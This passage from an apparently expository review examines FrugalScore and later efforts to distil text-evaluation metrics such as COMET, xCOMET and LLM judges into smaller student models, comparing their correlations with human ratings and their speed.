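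| WMT | BERTScore, RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 37.5 | 40.5 | 41.7 |
| WMT | BERTScore, DeBERTa-XLarge | 44.5 | 38.0 | 41.5 | 43.0 |
| WMT | MoverScore, BERT-base | 44.0 | 39.8 | 42.8 | 43.6 |

On summaries, the Tiny student of MoverScore scores 67.3, slightly higher than MoverScore's 66.5, although it has 4.4 million parameters and its teacher has 110 million. On translations, it scores 39.8, compared with MoverScore's 44.0. The Medium students come within about 1.5 points of their teachers on both tests.

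Kamal Eddine and colleagues conclude that every student beats BERTScore computed with a miniature network, but this holds in only 34 of the 36 comparisons. Both exceptions are students of RoBERTa. The Tiny one loses by 0.1 on translations, and the Medium one loses by 0.3 on TAC's responsiveness score. The advantage depends heavily on the task. When the teacher uses BERT-base, the synthetic training adds 9.5 points to a Tiny network's score on summaries but only 0.8 on translations. A third of the training pairs are news summaries, which may explain part of the gap.

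A better teacher does not always produce a better student. On translations, BERTScore with DeBERTa scores highest among the teachers, at 44.5, but its Tiny student scores 38.0, below the Tiny student of BERTScore with BERT-base. MoverScore's students are the best at all three sizes. Students of the same size run at the same speed, so MoverScore is the best choice of teacher for translations. Its slowness matters only while it labels the pairs.

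A developer who ranks whole systems would see smaller losses, except for German to English, where the system-level correlation is 88.1 for MoverScore and 81.8 for its Tiny student. Averaged over all seven languages, the correlations are 95.2 and 94.0.

### What "96.8%" measures

In both the first version and the one published in 2022, the FrugalScore abstract says the method retains 96.8% of the original metrics' performance. This figure is the average of 36 ratios, one for each student on each of the three human measures. Each ratio is the student's correlation with human scores divided by the teacher's. For the Tiny student trained on MoverScore, the ratio on translations is 39.8/44.0, or 90%.

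Two thirds of the ratios come from TAC, where the students do best. On translations alone, the average is 94%, or 89% for the Tiny students.

The ratio also doesn't measure how well a student agrees with its teacher. If a teacher's correlation with human scores is *a* and its student's is *b*, the correlation between student and teacher can lie anywhere in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

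With *a* = 0.440 and *b* = 0.398, the correlation between the student's and teacher's scores could be anywhere from −0.65 to almost 1. It is surely near the top of that range, since the student trained on the teacher's scores, but Kamal Eddine and colleagues do not report it. Someone who replaces MoverScore with its student can expect similar agreement with people on average, but not the same score for a particular text, so they can't use old MoverScore results to predict the student's scores.

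### Taking the speed claim apart

Kamal Eddine and colleagues also report that the students run 24 times faster than their teachers on average. The measured times in the table include preparing the text.

| Metric | Network | Parameters | TAC summaries | WMT translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | BERT-Medium | 41.7 million | 2 min 28 s | 2 min 4 s |
| BERTScore | BERT-base | 110 million | 3 min 28 s | 2 min 9 s |
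| BERTScore | RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 5 min 17 s | 3 min 3 s |
| BERTScore | DeBERTa-XLarge | 900 million | 6 min 20 s | 3 min 49 s |
| MoverScore | BERT-base | 110 million | 301 min 29 s | 64 min 32 s |
| FrugalScore | BERT-Tiny | 4.4 million | 1 min 28 s | 1 min 18 s |
| FrugalScore | BERT-Small | 29.1 million | 2 min 29 s | 1 min 35 s |
| FrugalScore | BERT-Medium | 41.7 million | 3 min 41 s | 1 min 55 s |

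On TAC, the Tiny students are 54 times faster on average, but this is the mean of 2.4, 3.6, 4.3 and 205, where the 205 is for MoverScore. MoverScore raises the average in the same way at every size and on both tests. Without it, the average speed-up falls from 24 to about 2.1.

The text of the FrugalScore paper also gives speed-ups of 32 and 21 for the Small and Medium students on WMT, but those are the TAC figures. The WMT speed-ups calculated from the times in the table are 12 and 10. The overall speed-up of 24 is correct because it was calculated from the right times.

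On TAC, the Medium students took 3 minutes 41 seconds, longer than the 3 minutes 28 seconds for BERTScore with BERT-base, even though the students' network is less than half the size. BERTScore with the students' BERT-Medium network took 2 minutes 28 seconds. The students are probably slower because they process the two texts joined together, while BERTScore processes them separately. BERT compares every token with every other token in its input, so two texts of 100 tokens need 2 × 100² = 20,000 comparisons per layer when separate and 200² = 40,000 when joined. The difference matters less for single sentences, and on translations the Medium student is slightly faster than BERTScore on the same network.

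BERTScore can also compute each text's token vectors once and reuse them across pairs. In the 2008 TAC data, each group of documents has summaries from 58 systems and four references, which make 232 pairs. BERTScore needs token vectors for only those 62 texts, while a student has to process all 232 pairs.

FrugalScore therefore saves little time for a user who already runs BERTScore on a graphics card. On the TAC data, a Tiny student is two minutes faster than BERTScore on BERT-base, so it takes 300 such runs to make up for the ten hours of training, and more to make up for the labelling time. For a user of MoverScore, two runs make up for the ten hours. Most users can skip both training and labelling because Kamal Eddine and colleagues have published the trained students.

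### Why MoverScore took five hours

Measurements disagree about what makes MoverScore slow. In *Can we do that simpler?*, Grünwald, Leiter and Eger (2022) timed each step of MoverScore on translations, one segment at a time. Computing the BERT vectors took 285 milliseconds, and solving the transport problem took less than 6. In the FrugalScore timings, however, the transport problem must account for nearly all of the extra time MoverScore takes over BERTScore, because both metrics use the same vectors.

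The two results are compatible. Transport time grows with the cube of the text length, so a step that takes 6 milliseconds for a translated sentence takes about 360 for a TAC summary four times as long, which is close to the half second per pair in the FrugalScore test. A graphics card that processes many texts at once also makes the BERT step much faster than 285 milliseconds, but it does not speed up a transport solver that handles one pair at a time.

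Grünwald and colleagues also tried two faster substitutes for the exact transport calculation. One compares only the average vectors of the two texts. The other drops one of the two constraints on the flow, which is essentially the greedy matching of BERTScore. Both cut the calculation to under a millisecond, but the total time barely changed. The average correlation with human scores fell from 0.54 to 0.43 and 0.39.

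That drop is surprising because Zhao and colleagues had found almost no difference between greedy matching and exact transport on the same vectors. In *EffEval*, an extended version of the study, Larionov, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) say they can't rule out a mistake in their implementation. The speed result does not depend on it.

### Small networks in the original formula

BERTScore also takes less compute if it keeps its formula but uses a smaller network. Kamal Eddine and colleagues tested this with the BERT miniatures, which did worse than FrugalScore. But the miniatures are weak at computing BERTScore because they were pretrained directly on text. Grünwald and colleagues used better small networks, chiefly TinyBERT (a different model from BERT-Tiny). TinyBERT has 4 layers and vectors of 312 numbers, and was trained to imitate both the output and the internal vectors of BERT-base.

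The table shows results for BERTScore, MoverScore and BaryScore, three metrics of the same family, averaged over WMT data from 2015, 2016 and 2021. It compares each network with BERT-base on an ordinary processor.

| Network | Share of BERT-base's correlation with human scores | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 99% | 1.6 times |
| TinyBERT | 97% | 5.4 times |
| BERT-Tiny | 88% | 9.0 times |

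TinyBERT thus keeps 97% of the correlation without synthetic pairs or new training, about the same as FrugalScore's headline figure. The two percentages come from different tests and baselines, so they don't show which method is better.

Grünwald and colleagues also ran FrugalScore's published students on their own data. The best one reached an average correlation of 0.580. On a GPU, the students were faster than the metrics with swapped networks. On a CPU, all the swapped metrics were faster than two of the best students, and MoverScore with TinyBERT offered the best balance of speed and quality. Grünwald and colleagues conclude that swapping the network can already match or beat a student trained on synthetic data.

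Grünwald and colleagues' conclusion is limited to translation, where synthetic training had added least in the original tests, and they did not test summaries, where it had added most. Zhao and colleagues, who made MoverScore, recommend a DistilBERT version to users who care about speed, so the five-hour figure is for a slower version.

How much time a small network saves depends on the hardware. Larionov and colleagues consider an evaluation of 50 translation systems on five language pairs with 30,000 segments each, or 7.5 million segments in total. Scoring these one at a time on a GPU takes BERTScore 71 hours with RoBERTa-large and 31 hours with TinyBERT. On a CPU, it takes more than 950 hours with RoBERTa-large and just under 45 hours with TinyBERT.

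A smaller model saves less time when a graphics card scores many segments at once, which is how the card works best. On 2015 data, BERTScore took 21 milliseconds per segment with BERT-base and 7 with BERT-Tiny when the card scored one segment at a time, but 2 with either when it scored 64 at a time. FrugalScore's two- to fourfold gains over BERTScore on a graphics card are consistent with this. Its small models are more useful to people who have no graphics card, or one too small to hold RoBERTa or DeBERTa, unless BERTScore with a different network serves them better.

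### Why a student can beat its teacher

Kamal Eddine and colleagues point out that some students' scores agree with human judgments better than their teachers' scores do. This happens only with the pyramid score on TAC, where five of the twelve students outperform their teachers. With the responsiveness score and on the WMT translations, no student beats its teacher, and one ties.

The margins also vary by year. The Tiny student of MoverScore leads by 3.3 points in 2010 and by about half a point in 2009 and 2011, but trails by 1.1 in 2008. The Small student of BERTScore with DeBERTa leads by 4.7 points in 2010 and trails in 2008 and 2009. The 2010 contest had the fewest systems, and BERTScore's results also vary most between underlying networks that year. Kamal Eddine and colleagues trained each student only once, so part of the lead may be due to chance.

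There is still good reason to expect such results, because a teacher's score mixes real differences in quality with quirks, such as giving the names of two languages a high similarity. A small student can't reproduce every quirk. If it learns the regular part of the score and misses the rest, it can match human judgement better than the teacher does.

A student can correlate better with text quality than its teacher does if it doesn't learn the teacher's errors. For example, if the teacher's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same variance, the teacher's correlation with quality is 0.71. A student that captures 80% of the variance in quality and none of the error has a correlation of 0.89 with quality, but only 0.63 with the teacher. Real teachers' errors are partly systematic, though, and a student learns that part too.

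The student can also relate the words of the two texts in every layer, while BERTScore compares them only at the end, using a fixed rule. Kamal Eddine and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the student learning the similarity function. They don't test this against other explanations, such as the news summaries in the training data. Training a BERTScore student without the summaries and testing it on TAC at full scale would help separate these explanations.

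### Adding human ratings

The optional last stage is fine-tuning on human ratings. Kamal Eddine and colleagues tried it on TAC with BERT-Small. They trained on the pyramid scores of one year, used two other years to choose the best of four passes, and tested on the remaining year. They compared a model that had first learned BERTScore from the synthetic pairs with one that had not, and ran each set-up three times.

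The table gives the average correlation over the three test years, again multiplied by 100. The column for synthetic pairs alone gives the untuned student's average over the same years.

| Year of the ratings | Synthetic pairs only | Ratings only | Synthetic pairs, then ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 71.0 |
| 2009 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 67.5 |
| 2010 | 65.4 | 63.1 | 68.7 |
| 2011 | 65.8 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
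| Average | 64.7 | 63.9 | 69.1 |

Models trained only on synthetic pairs perform about as well as models trained only on one year of ratings, and training on both improves on either by roughly 4 to 5 points. The combined models beat all four teachers' averages on TAC. The gain from the synthetic stage is much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which had standard deviations of at most 1.4 points and mostly below 0.6.

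The synthetic stage appears to help more here than in BLEURT's main experiments, although the measures differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Two features of the test favour the synthetic stage. BERT-Small is much smaller than either of BLEURT's networks, and the smaller BLEURT gained more from synthetic pretraining than the larger one. Ratings are also scarce, since the 2008 data contain about 11,000 pairs but only 2,784 rated summaries, each paired with four references.

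The test years closely resemble the training years because all four come from the same series of contests. The experiment does not show how well a student tuned on TAC would evaluate other summaries. Kamal Eddine and colleagues did not fine-tune on translations.

### Which pairs help

To find out which sources matter, Kamal Eddine and colleagues trained BERT-Small on smaller sets of 120,000 pairs, with BERTScore on BERT-base as the teacher. Besides pairs from the three sources, they used randomly matched texts as negative examples, in case a model trained only on related texts came to treat any two texts as similar. One set had 30,000 pairs of each of the four kinds. Each of the others left out one kind and had 40,000 pairs of each remaining kind.

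Leaving out the random pairs improved results on both TAC and WMT. Leaving out any other source made them worse, and back-translated subtitles mattered most. Kamal Eddine and colleagues suggest that random pairs don't help because real evaluation data rarely contain completely unrelated texts.

A second possible explanation is that all the sets have the same size, so random pairs replace useful ones. A quarter of the training set then teaches the model the easy task of telling related texts from unrelated ones, which leaves fewer examples of the fine differences that evaluation depends on. A smaller share of random pairs might do no harm. The sets are also about a fortieth the size of the full one, and a source that is useful among 120,000 pairs may add less among 4.5 million.

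The importance of the subtitles fits BLEURT's use of back-translation to obtain paraphrases. Kamal Eddine and colleagues did not test BLEURT's other methods, such as word dropping.

### How different is FrugalScore from BLEURT?

Kamal Eddine and colleagues list several differences between their method and BLEURT's. The most important is that BLEURT's synthetic stage prepares a large model to learn from human ratings, while FrugalScore's produces a small model that is ready for use. Some of the other differences are smaller than they appear.

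The claim that BLEURT can't score anything until it is fine-tuned overlooks its BERTScore head. Used through that head, BLEURT is in effect a model trained to reproduce BERTScore, alongside eight other tasks. It would save little time, though, because its network is as large as the one BERTScore uses.

BLEURT's synthetic stage and FrugalScore both train a BERT model to predict scores that existing metrics gave to artificial pairs, without human labels, although Kamal Eddine and colleagues describe BLEURT's stage as self-supervised and their own as supervised. When Sellam and colleagues used BERTScore as the only signal, their method was very close to FrugalScore's recipe with fine-tuning.

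The FrugalScore paper also claims that FrugalScore suits any task by design, while BLEURT was made for translation. But BLEURT was meant for text generation in general and was also tested on descriptions of data. Without ratings of such descriptions to train on, it matched BERTScore only after training on WMT ratings. FrugalScore was tested on summaries and translations, and summaries and back-translations make up most of its training pairs. Its performance on other tasks is unknown, and it is unlikely to transfer better than the metric it learned to reproduce.

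A direct comparison would settle most of these questions, but Kamal Eddine and colleagues did not include BLEURT in their tests, and neither team trained one network on both sets of synthetic pairs.

Kamal Eddine and colleagues also distinguish FrugalScore from distillation, the usual name for training a small model on a large one's output. They argue that distillation was designed for classification and uses a cross-entropy loss, while FrugalScore predicts a number and uses squared error. This difference is more in the loss function than in the method. Their own list of published models has columns labeled "Student" and "Teacher", and Grünwald and colleagues call FrugalScore a distilled metric.

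### Later uses

Hugging Face's evaluation library includes FrugalScore. The library's default model is the Tiny student of BERTScore with BERT-base. The Tiny student of MoverScore is a better choice at that size, because it runs at the same speed and did better in the original tests on both summaries and translations.

The library also cuts its input at 128 tokens unless the user raises the limit. A student model takes both texts as one input, so two 100-word summaries would lose part of their text. In the library's documentation, the unrelated phrases *hello world* and *hugging face* score 0.42. As with raw BERTScore, 0.42 therefore doesn't mean a candidate is 42% right, and the scores are useful mainly for comparing texts.

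FrugalScore is trained only to reproduce its teacher's score, so it captures fluency only as far as BERTScore or MoverScore does. Some later users have misunderstood this. *DPS* (2025), a study of automatic summaries of software design patterns, used a FrugalScore model trained on MoverScore. It credits the metric with weighing fluency, coherence and relevance, and describes it as combining a word-overlap part with an optional task-specific part, though FrugalScore has neither.

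The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* mistakenly lists FrugalScore as a measure of energy and resource use, such as joules per inference. The name refers to how little compute the metric needs to run. Its scores don't measure the resources used by the system that produced the text.

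## Small copies of metrics trained on human ratings, 2021 to 2026

FrugalScore's teachers, BERTScore and MoverScore, follow fixed rules, so its published students contain nothing learned from human ratings. Metrics trained on ratings agree better with human judgments, but by 2021 the best of them had around half a billion parameters. Several groups therefore tried to copy such metrics into smaller models.

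The method is distillation, and for a metric it takes three steps. The developers fine-tune a large network on all the human ratings they can get, which makes it the teacher *T*. They then collect or generate a large set of pairs that nobody has rated, and run the teacher on each one. Finally they train a small student *S* to reproduce these pseudo-labels. For *M* pairs of a reference *x* and a candidate *x̃*, the usual loss is

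$$\ell_{\text{distill}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(T(x_m,\tilde x_m) - S(x_m,\tilde x_m)\bigr)^2$$

The number of human ratings is fixed, but *M* can be as large as the developers' budget allows. The pseudo-labels should also be less noisy than single human marks, because the teacher has fitted hundreds of thousands of marks and much of their random error averages out. But the loss treats the teacher's systematic mistakes as correct.

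### RemBERT, 2021: one teacher and five students

Pu and colleagues' teacher model was RemBERT, a 32-layer relative of multilingual BERT that covers 104 languages and has 579 million parameters. As students, they pre-trained smaller versions with 3, 6 and 12 layers, which have 30, 45 and 167 million parameters respectively.

Small networks have trouble with many languages because all the languages share the same few parameters. To measure the effect, Pu and colleagues pre-trained the small versions again on 18 languages instead of 104, then fine-tuned them as before. Agreement with human ratings rose in 21 of 24 comparisons. But a metric fine-tuned directly on ratings needs to cover many languages, because ratings exist for only about a dozen and the others depend on transfer.

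Distillation weakens the constraint imposed by scarce human ratings, because the teacher can label text in any language it covers. Pu and colleagues altered Wikipedia sentences with BLEURT's three methods to produce 84 million sentence pairs in 13 languages. Three of these languages (Polish, Japanese and Tamil) had no human ratings in the training data. The students trained on 64 million examples, a hundred times as many as in ordinary fine-tuning.

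Pu and colleagues then divided the languages among five student models. They grouped languages by family, or by geography when a language would otherwise have been alone, so Tamil joined Hindi and Persian, and Japanese joined Chinese and Burmese. The table gives DARR, multiplied by 100, for translation out of English in the 2020 WMT data, averaged over seven target languages. The teacher scored 52.3.

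| How the student trained | 3 layers | 6 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings, one student | 36.9 | 40.3 | 43.8 |
| Human ratings, five students | 32.7 | 36.6 | 40.6 |
| Teacher's scores on the rated pairs | 34.8 | 40.4 | 44.8 |
| Teacher's scores on rated and synthetic pairs | 39.1 | 42.6 | 47.3 |
| The same, five students | 40.1 | 44.4 | 48.4 |

The 12-layer student gains 4.6 points in all and reaches about 92.5% of the teacher's score with less than a third of its parameters. Replacing human ratings with the teacher's scores on the same pairs adds 1.0 point, the synthetic pairs add 2.5 and the division into five adds 1.1. For the 3-layer student, that replacement alone lowers the score by 2.1 points. Cleaner labels alone are therefore not enough, and most of the benefit comes from having far more text to label.

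At 12 layers, the synthetic pairs added about 2.1 points on average for Polish, Japanese and Tamil, which had no ratings, and 2.8 for the four languages with ratings. Chinese gained the most, 6.1 points.

The synthetic pairs also make it possible to divide the languages into five groups. Without them, the division lowered the 12-layer students' scores by 3.2 points. Tamil's score fell from 62.2 to 48.4, probably because Gujarati is the only language in its group with ratings. With synthetic pairs, Tamil scored 63.7.

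Even then, the division did not help everywhere. At 12 layers, four of the seven target languages lost between 0.3 and 1.6 points. The whole gain came from the student for Slavic and neighbouring languages, which beat the single student by 5.0 points on Czech, 3.9 on Polish and 2.0 on Russian. This student covers 18 languages, more than any of the others, so a short list of languages can't explain its gain. The close relationship between Czech, Polish and Russian may explain it, but Pu and colleagues did not try other groupings.

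The 12-layer student scores 86 pairs per second on a graphics card, 2.5 to 3 times as many as the original RemBERT. At least half of that speed-up comes from batching texts of similar length, which requires no distillation.

### COMETinho, 2022: real translations and five teachers in one

Rei, Farinha and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for COMETINHO*, distilled COMET. Their teacher was an ensemble of five COMET models trained from different random starting points, to reduce the effect of chance in any single training run. The student has the same design as COMET but a smaller network, with 119 million parameters instead of 582 million.

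The student's training data came from 25 million sentence pairs in 15 language pairs, taken from a public collection of translated texts and filtered for quality. Each source was machine-translated twice, once by a model trained for that language pair and once through an intermediate language, which usually gave a worse translation. After scoring, this gave 45 million examples. Because no sentences were deliberately damaged, the candidates contain the errors of real systems but few of the gross failures that word dropping produces.

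| Metric | Parameters | Well-resourced languages | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 179 million | 0.193 | 0.303 |
| COMET | 582 million | 0.271 | 0.392 |
| COMET, pruned | 460 million | 0.266 | 0.377 |
| COMET, distilled | 119 million | 0.258 | 0.344 |

The first column gives Kendall correlations with MQM ratings for three language pairs, and the second gives a DARR-style correlation for seven others, so the columns can't be compared directly. The distilled model keeps 95% of COMET's correlation in the first column and 88% in the second. On English to Hausa, the correlation falls from 0.234 to 0.145, below both BERTScore and chrF, a metric that counts shared runs of characters.

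Rei and colleagues see this as confirmation that small models have too little capacity to generalize across languages. However, the loss may depend on which languages the 45 million examples cover as well as on the size of the network. English to Japanese, which is in the second group, lost 0.050, about the group's average, although Japanese text is plentiful.

The distilled model is about 2.1 times as fast as COMET, a much smaller speedup than its size would suggest. This is because a large part of the network is its table of word vectors, which takes memory but almost no computing time. Rei and colleagues gained as much speed by changing the program. Like BERTScore, COMET processes each text separately, so it can store the vectors of a source and reference and reuse them for every system that translated the same sentence. Reusing vectors and batching texts by length cut the time for scoring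 eight systems from 266 seconds to 92.

Such savings matter most when a metric helps choose translations. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, a system generates many candidates for one sentence and keeps the one that scores highest on average against the others. With 200 candidates, BLEURT would run its whole network almost 40,000 times per sentence. COMET can process each candidate once and then only combine the stored vectors.

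### Students that work without the reference, 2023

Gowda, Kocmi and Junczys-Dowmunt (2023), of the Marian team at Microsoft, used distillation in *COMETOID* to build metrics for quality estimation, which scores a translation from the source without a reference. They scored about 11 million translations with COMET-22, which uses a reference, then trained students to predict those scores from only the source and the candidate. The students are no smaller than the teacher.

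The table shows how often each metric ranked two translation systems in the same order as human raters did on the 2022 WMT data. The first column of results covers 13 language pairs rated on overall quality scales, and the second covers three pairs with MQM ratings.

| Metric | Needs a reference | Overall ratings | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 (teacher) | yes | 0.839 | 0.839 |
| Student, translations up to 2021 | no | 0.848 | 0.788 |
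| Student, translations up to 2022 | no | 0.857 | 0.807 |
| Student, translations up to 2023 | no | 0.859 | 0.803 |
| chrF (teacher) | yes | 0.758 | 0.734 |
| Student of chrF | no | 0.832 | 0.777 |

The students beat the teacher on overall ratings, although they have less information, but trail it by 3 to 5 points on MQM. In the last row, chrF's student did as well on overall ratings as COMETKiwi, an established quality estimation metric trained on human ratings, even though neither chrF nor its student was trained on any.

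A student can gain from losing the reference because of what the training target becomes. With the reference *r* hidden, the best prediction for a source *s* and candidate *c* is the teacher's average score over all the references that might have accompanied them:

$$S^*(s,c) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,T(s,c,r) \mid s,c\,\bigr]$$

Suppose half of all translators would write *buy* in some sentence and half would write *purchase*, and two candidate translations differ only in this word. chrF gives 0.9 to the candidate that matches the reference and 0.7 to the other, so which candidate scores higher depends on who wrote the reference. A student that doesn't see the reference does best by predicting 0.8 for both. This averaging removes part of the teacher's error, and chrF has the most error of this kind because it depends entirely on the reference's wording.

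Gowda and colleagues acknowledge that the test is open to dispute because two of the COMET-22 students and the chrF student were trained on the 2022 test translations, with the teacher's scores but no human ratings. The student trained only on translations up to 2021 had not seen the test translations, and it still beat the teacher on overall ratings, by 0.009. There is no similar test of the chrF student on translations it had not seen.

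### xCOMET-lite, 2024: from 10.7 billion parameters to 278 million

By 2023 the metrics used as teachers had grown about twentyfold. The largest version of xCOMET, a successor to COMET that also marks the errors in a translation, has 10.7 billion parameters and needs 22 gigabytes of graphics memory. In *xCOMET-lite*, Larionov, Seleznyov and colleagues (2024) distilled it into a 12-layer network with 278 million parameters.

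The researchers sampled 500,000 sentence pairs each for English-Russian, English-German and English-Chinese from a collection gathered automatically from the web. Because some of the translations were poor, they scored them all with xCOMET, the teacher model, and kept only the best as references. The teacher therefore influenced the choice of references as well as the labels. They then generated candidates with translation models of different ages and sizes. They made more candidates by dropping 15% of the reference's words, replacing 15% with a language model's guesses, translating the reference into French or Japanese and back, or combining back-translation with replacement. This produced 14 million examples.

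xCOMET attached two kinds of label to each. One was a score between 0 and 1. The other marked every token of the candidate as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. A single score for a 30-word sentence tells the student that something is wrong, and the token labels add where the problem is and how serious it is.

| Metric | Parameters | Kendall correlation, 2022 news |
|---|---|---|
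| xCOMET, largest | 10.7 billion | 0.432 |
| xCOMET, smaller version | 3.5 billion | 0.420 |
| xCOMET-lite | 278 million | 0.388 |
| BLEURT-20 | 579 million | 0.365 |
| COMET-22 | 581 million | 0.361 |
| COMETinho | 117 million | 0.311 |
| xCOMET-lite's network, human ratings only | 278 million | 0.298 |

According to the abstract, xCOMET-lite keeps 92.1% of its teacher's quality, but its score of 0.388 is only 89.8% of the teacher's 0.432. Larionov and colleagues do not explain the 92.1% figure. It is probably an average that includes a second test, on translations without references, where xCOMET-lite scored 0.363 and its teacher 0.385, or 94.3%. The average of the two percentages is 92.05%.

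The last row of the table is the best evidence for the value of the synthetic stage. The same network scored 0.298 when trained on MQM ratings alone, so distillation closed two thirds of the gap to the teacher. But xCOMET had also trained on direct assessments, and a student fine-tuned on both kinds of rating might have scored higher than 0.298. The distilled student and this baseline also differed in the number, variety and labels of their training examples, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes.

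Larionov and colleagues also quantized xCOMET, storing its parameters at 3 bits each. This cut the memory from 22 to 8 gigabytes and left the correlation at 0.435, but the model then scored only 3 translations per second on a consumer graphics card, compared with 10 for the original. The distilled model, xCOMET-lite, scored 146 per second and needed less than 2 gigabytes. Quantization is therefore better for keeping xCOMET's accuracy on a modest card, while xCOMET-lite is more practical for scoring millions of sentences.

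### HydraQE, 2026: one student with three heads

In *HydraQE*, Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026) applied the method to speech. Their metric takes a recording of a speaker and a written translation of it, without a transcript or a reference. They had only 28,509 human ratings, so they translated English sentences from two speech collections into German and Chinese with several systems, and scored the results with xCOMET and MetricX-24, a large Google metric trained on ratings and artificial errors. Unlike the student, both teachers used the transcript and the reference.

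HydraQE starts from a speech recognition model with 1.7 billion parameters and has three output heads on a shared network, one for human ratings and one for each teacher. Early in training all the examples were artificial or machine-scored, and the share with human ratings rose gradually to 9%. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier kept corrupted sentences with invented scores away from the human-rating head, because those sentences slightly lowered its agreement with people.

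The separate heads show what the student learns from each teacher. The table gives Kendall correlations for single segments and a measure of how well each metric orders whole systems, both multiplied by 100. The teachers ran on exact transcripts, without references.

| Scorer | Segments, development set | Systems, development set | Segments, test set | Systems, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 30.5 | 95.5 | – | – |
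| HydraQE, MetricX head | 35.6 | 94.5 | 28.6 | 95.7 |
| xCOMET | 33.0 | 66.8 | – | – |
| HydraQE, xCOMET head | 34.9 | 65.7 | 29.8 | 96.7 |
| HydraQE, human-rating head | 36.2 | 84.5 | 29.5 | 96.4 |

On the development set, each head nearly reproduced its teacher's ability to order systems. xCOMET ordered English-to-Chinese systems badly, scoring 45.8, and its head did worse, scoring 34.6, while MetricX and its head both scored above 90. The MetricX head gave more high scores to German translations, and the xCOMET head gave more to Chinese ones. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier attributed this difference to how the two teachers are calibrated.

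The test set weakens part of this evidence, because all three heads ordered systems well there and the xCOMET head did best. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier report that system-level figures on the development set varied widely during training, so the apparent weakness in Chinese may have been a chance result from a few systems. The difference in score range is harder to dismiss. Both pseudo-label heads give scores that cluster near the top of the scale, as automatic metrics tend to do with poor translations, and adding very bad artificial examples did not correct this.

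At the segment level, the student beat both teachers on the development set, even though the teachers had exact transcripts. Unlike the teachers, the shared network had also been trained on human ratings of speech translation, so the result is not evidence that distillation alone would have been enough. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier did not train a version without the pseudo-labels.

### Large language models as teachers

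A large language model (LLM) can also score text from a prompt that describes the task. An LLM judge of this kind needs no training on ratings, but each score costs far more than one from COMET. Researchers have been distilling these judges into smaller models since 2023, and work from 2026 shows mixed results.

In *TQLite*, Jawade and Wolfe (2026) compared judges on the 2022 WMT data and then distilled the best kind. Their teachers were OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. Each marked the errors in a translation in the style of MQM, and an MQM score was calculated from the marks. Jawade and Wolfe kept the 99,214 examples on which the teachers' scores were identical, used another model to merge duplicate marks, and fine-tuned two of Google's open Gemma 3 models on these examples. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked in the same order as in the human ratings, with ties taken into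 account for sentences.

| Scorer | Reference | Whole systems | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | no | 92.3 | 56.1 |
| o1, o3 and o4-mini, averaged | no | 89.8 | 57.1 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 83.9 | 57.4 |
| COMETKiwi | no | 78.8 | 55.3 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion, before training | no | 78.1 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion, distilled | no | 85.0 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion, before training | no | 86.5 | 53.4 |
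| Gemma 3, 4 billion, distilled | no | 82.5 | 53.1 |

The reasoning models are far better than COMET at ranking whole systems, but not at ranking sentences. The 12-billion-parameter student improved on both measures but still ranked sentences slightly less well than the much smaller COMETKiwi. This student has more parameters than the largest xCOMET. The 4-billion-parameter student seems to have got worse, but this is uncertain. Jawade and Wolfe elsewhere give 76.3 and 50.0 for the untrained 4-billion model with what appears to be the same prompt, and the student improved on those figures.

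They also varied the size and quality of the larger student's training set separately. Accuracy on sentences was 52.6% with 5,000 examples, 51.6% with 10,000, 53.5% with 20,000 and 55.3% with 99,000, with no sign of levelling off. At a fixed 20,000 examples, including ones on which the teachers disagreed lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 51.2%. But teachers agree most easily when neither finds an error, so keeping only the examples they agree on probably removes many of the difficult translations that a metric most needs to learn from. Jawade and Wolfe raise a similar concern about harder errors.

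An LLM judge can also supply the labels for an ordinary COMET model. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026), in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, had GPT-4o mark errors in 20,703 Chinese-to-English and 10,121 English-to-German translations. They trained one COMET model on these marks and, for comparison, another on human MQM marks. Neither model uses reference translations.

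With a simple prompt, GPT-4o found 3.3 errors per segment where human annotators found 1.6. Wang and colleagues therefore had it rate each error's severity from 1 to 5, discarded the 1s and 2s, and counted 3s as minor errors and 4s and 5s as major ones. That left about 1.4 errors per segment.

| Segments | Number | COMET from human marks | COMET from GPT-4o marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, all | 4,806 | 0.290 | 0.272 |
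| Quality below 0.8 | 1,304 | 0.294 | 0.370 |
| Quality 0.9 to 1.0 | 2,592 | 0.016 | −0.085 |
| English to German, all | 1,187 | 0.243 | 0.137 |
| Quality below 0.8 | 216 | 0.402 | 0.439 |
| Quality 0.9 to 1.0 | 796 | −0.004 | −0.131 |

These are Kendall correlations with human scores. Training on GPT-4o labels gave a better metric for poor translations and a worse one for nearly perfect translations, where its ranking correlated slightly negatively with the human one. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o labels errors more consistently than people do, which would help when translations contain real errors. In good translations, GPT-4o marks subtle faults that human annotators let pass, and the metric trained on its labels seems to have learned to do the same. More than half of the test segments are nearly perfect, so the metric trained on human labels does better overall. Its advantage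 is larger than Wang and colleagues' text suggests. The text says the GPT-4o labels gave a higher Pearson correlation on both language pairs, but the reported correlations are 0.513 with GPT-4o labels against 0.470 with human labels for Chinese to English, and 0.447 against 0.503 for English to German.

An LLM judge's scores can leave out some of what the model encodes about summary quality, and a student metric trained only on those scores has no access to that information. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, examined the internal activations of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 models while they scored summaries. Simple predictors trained on expert ratings, using a few dozen internal features, usually agreed with experts better than the models' own scores did.

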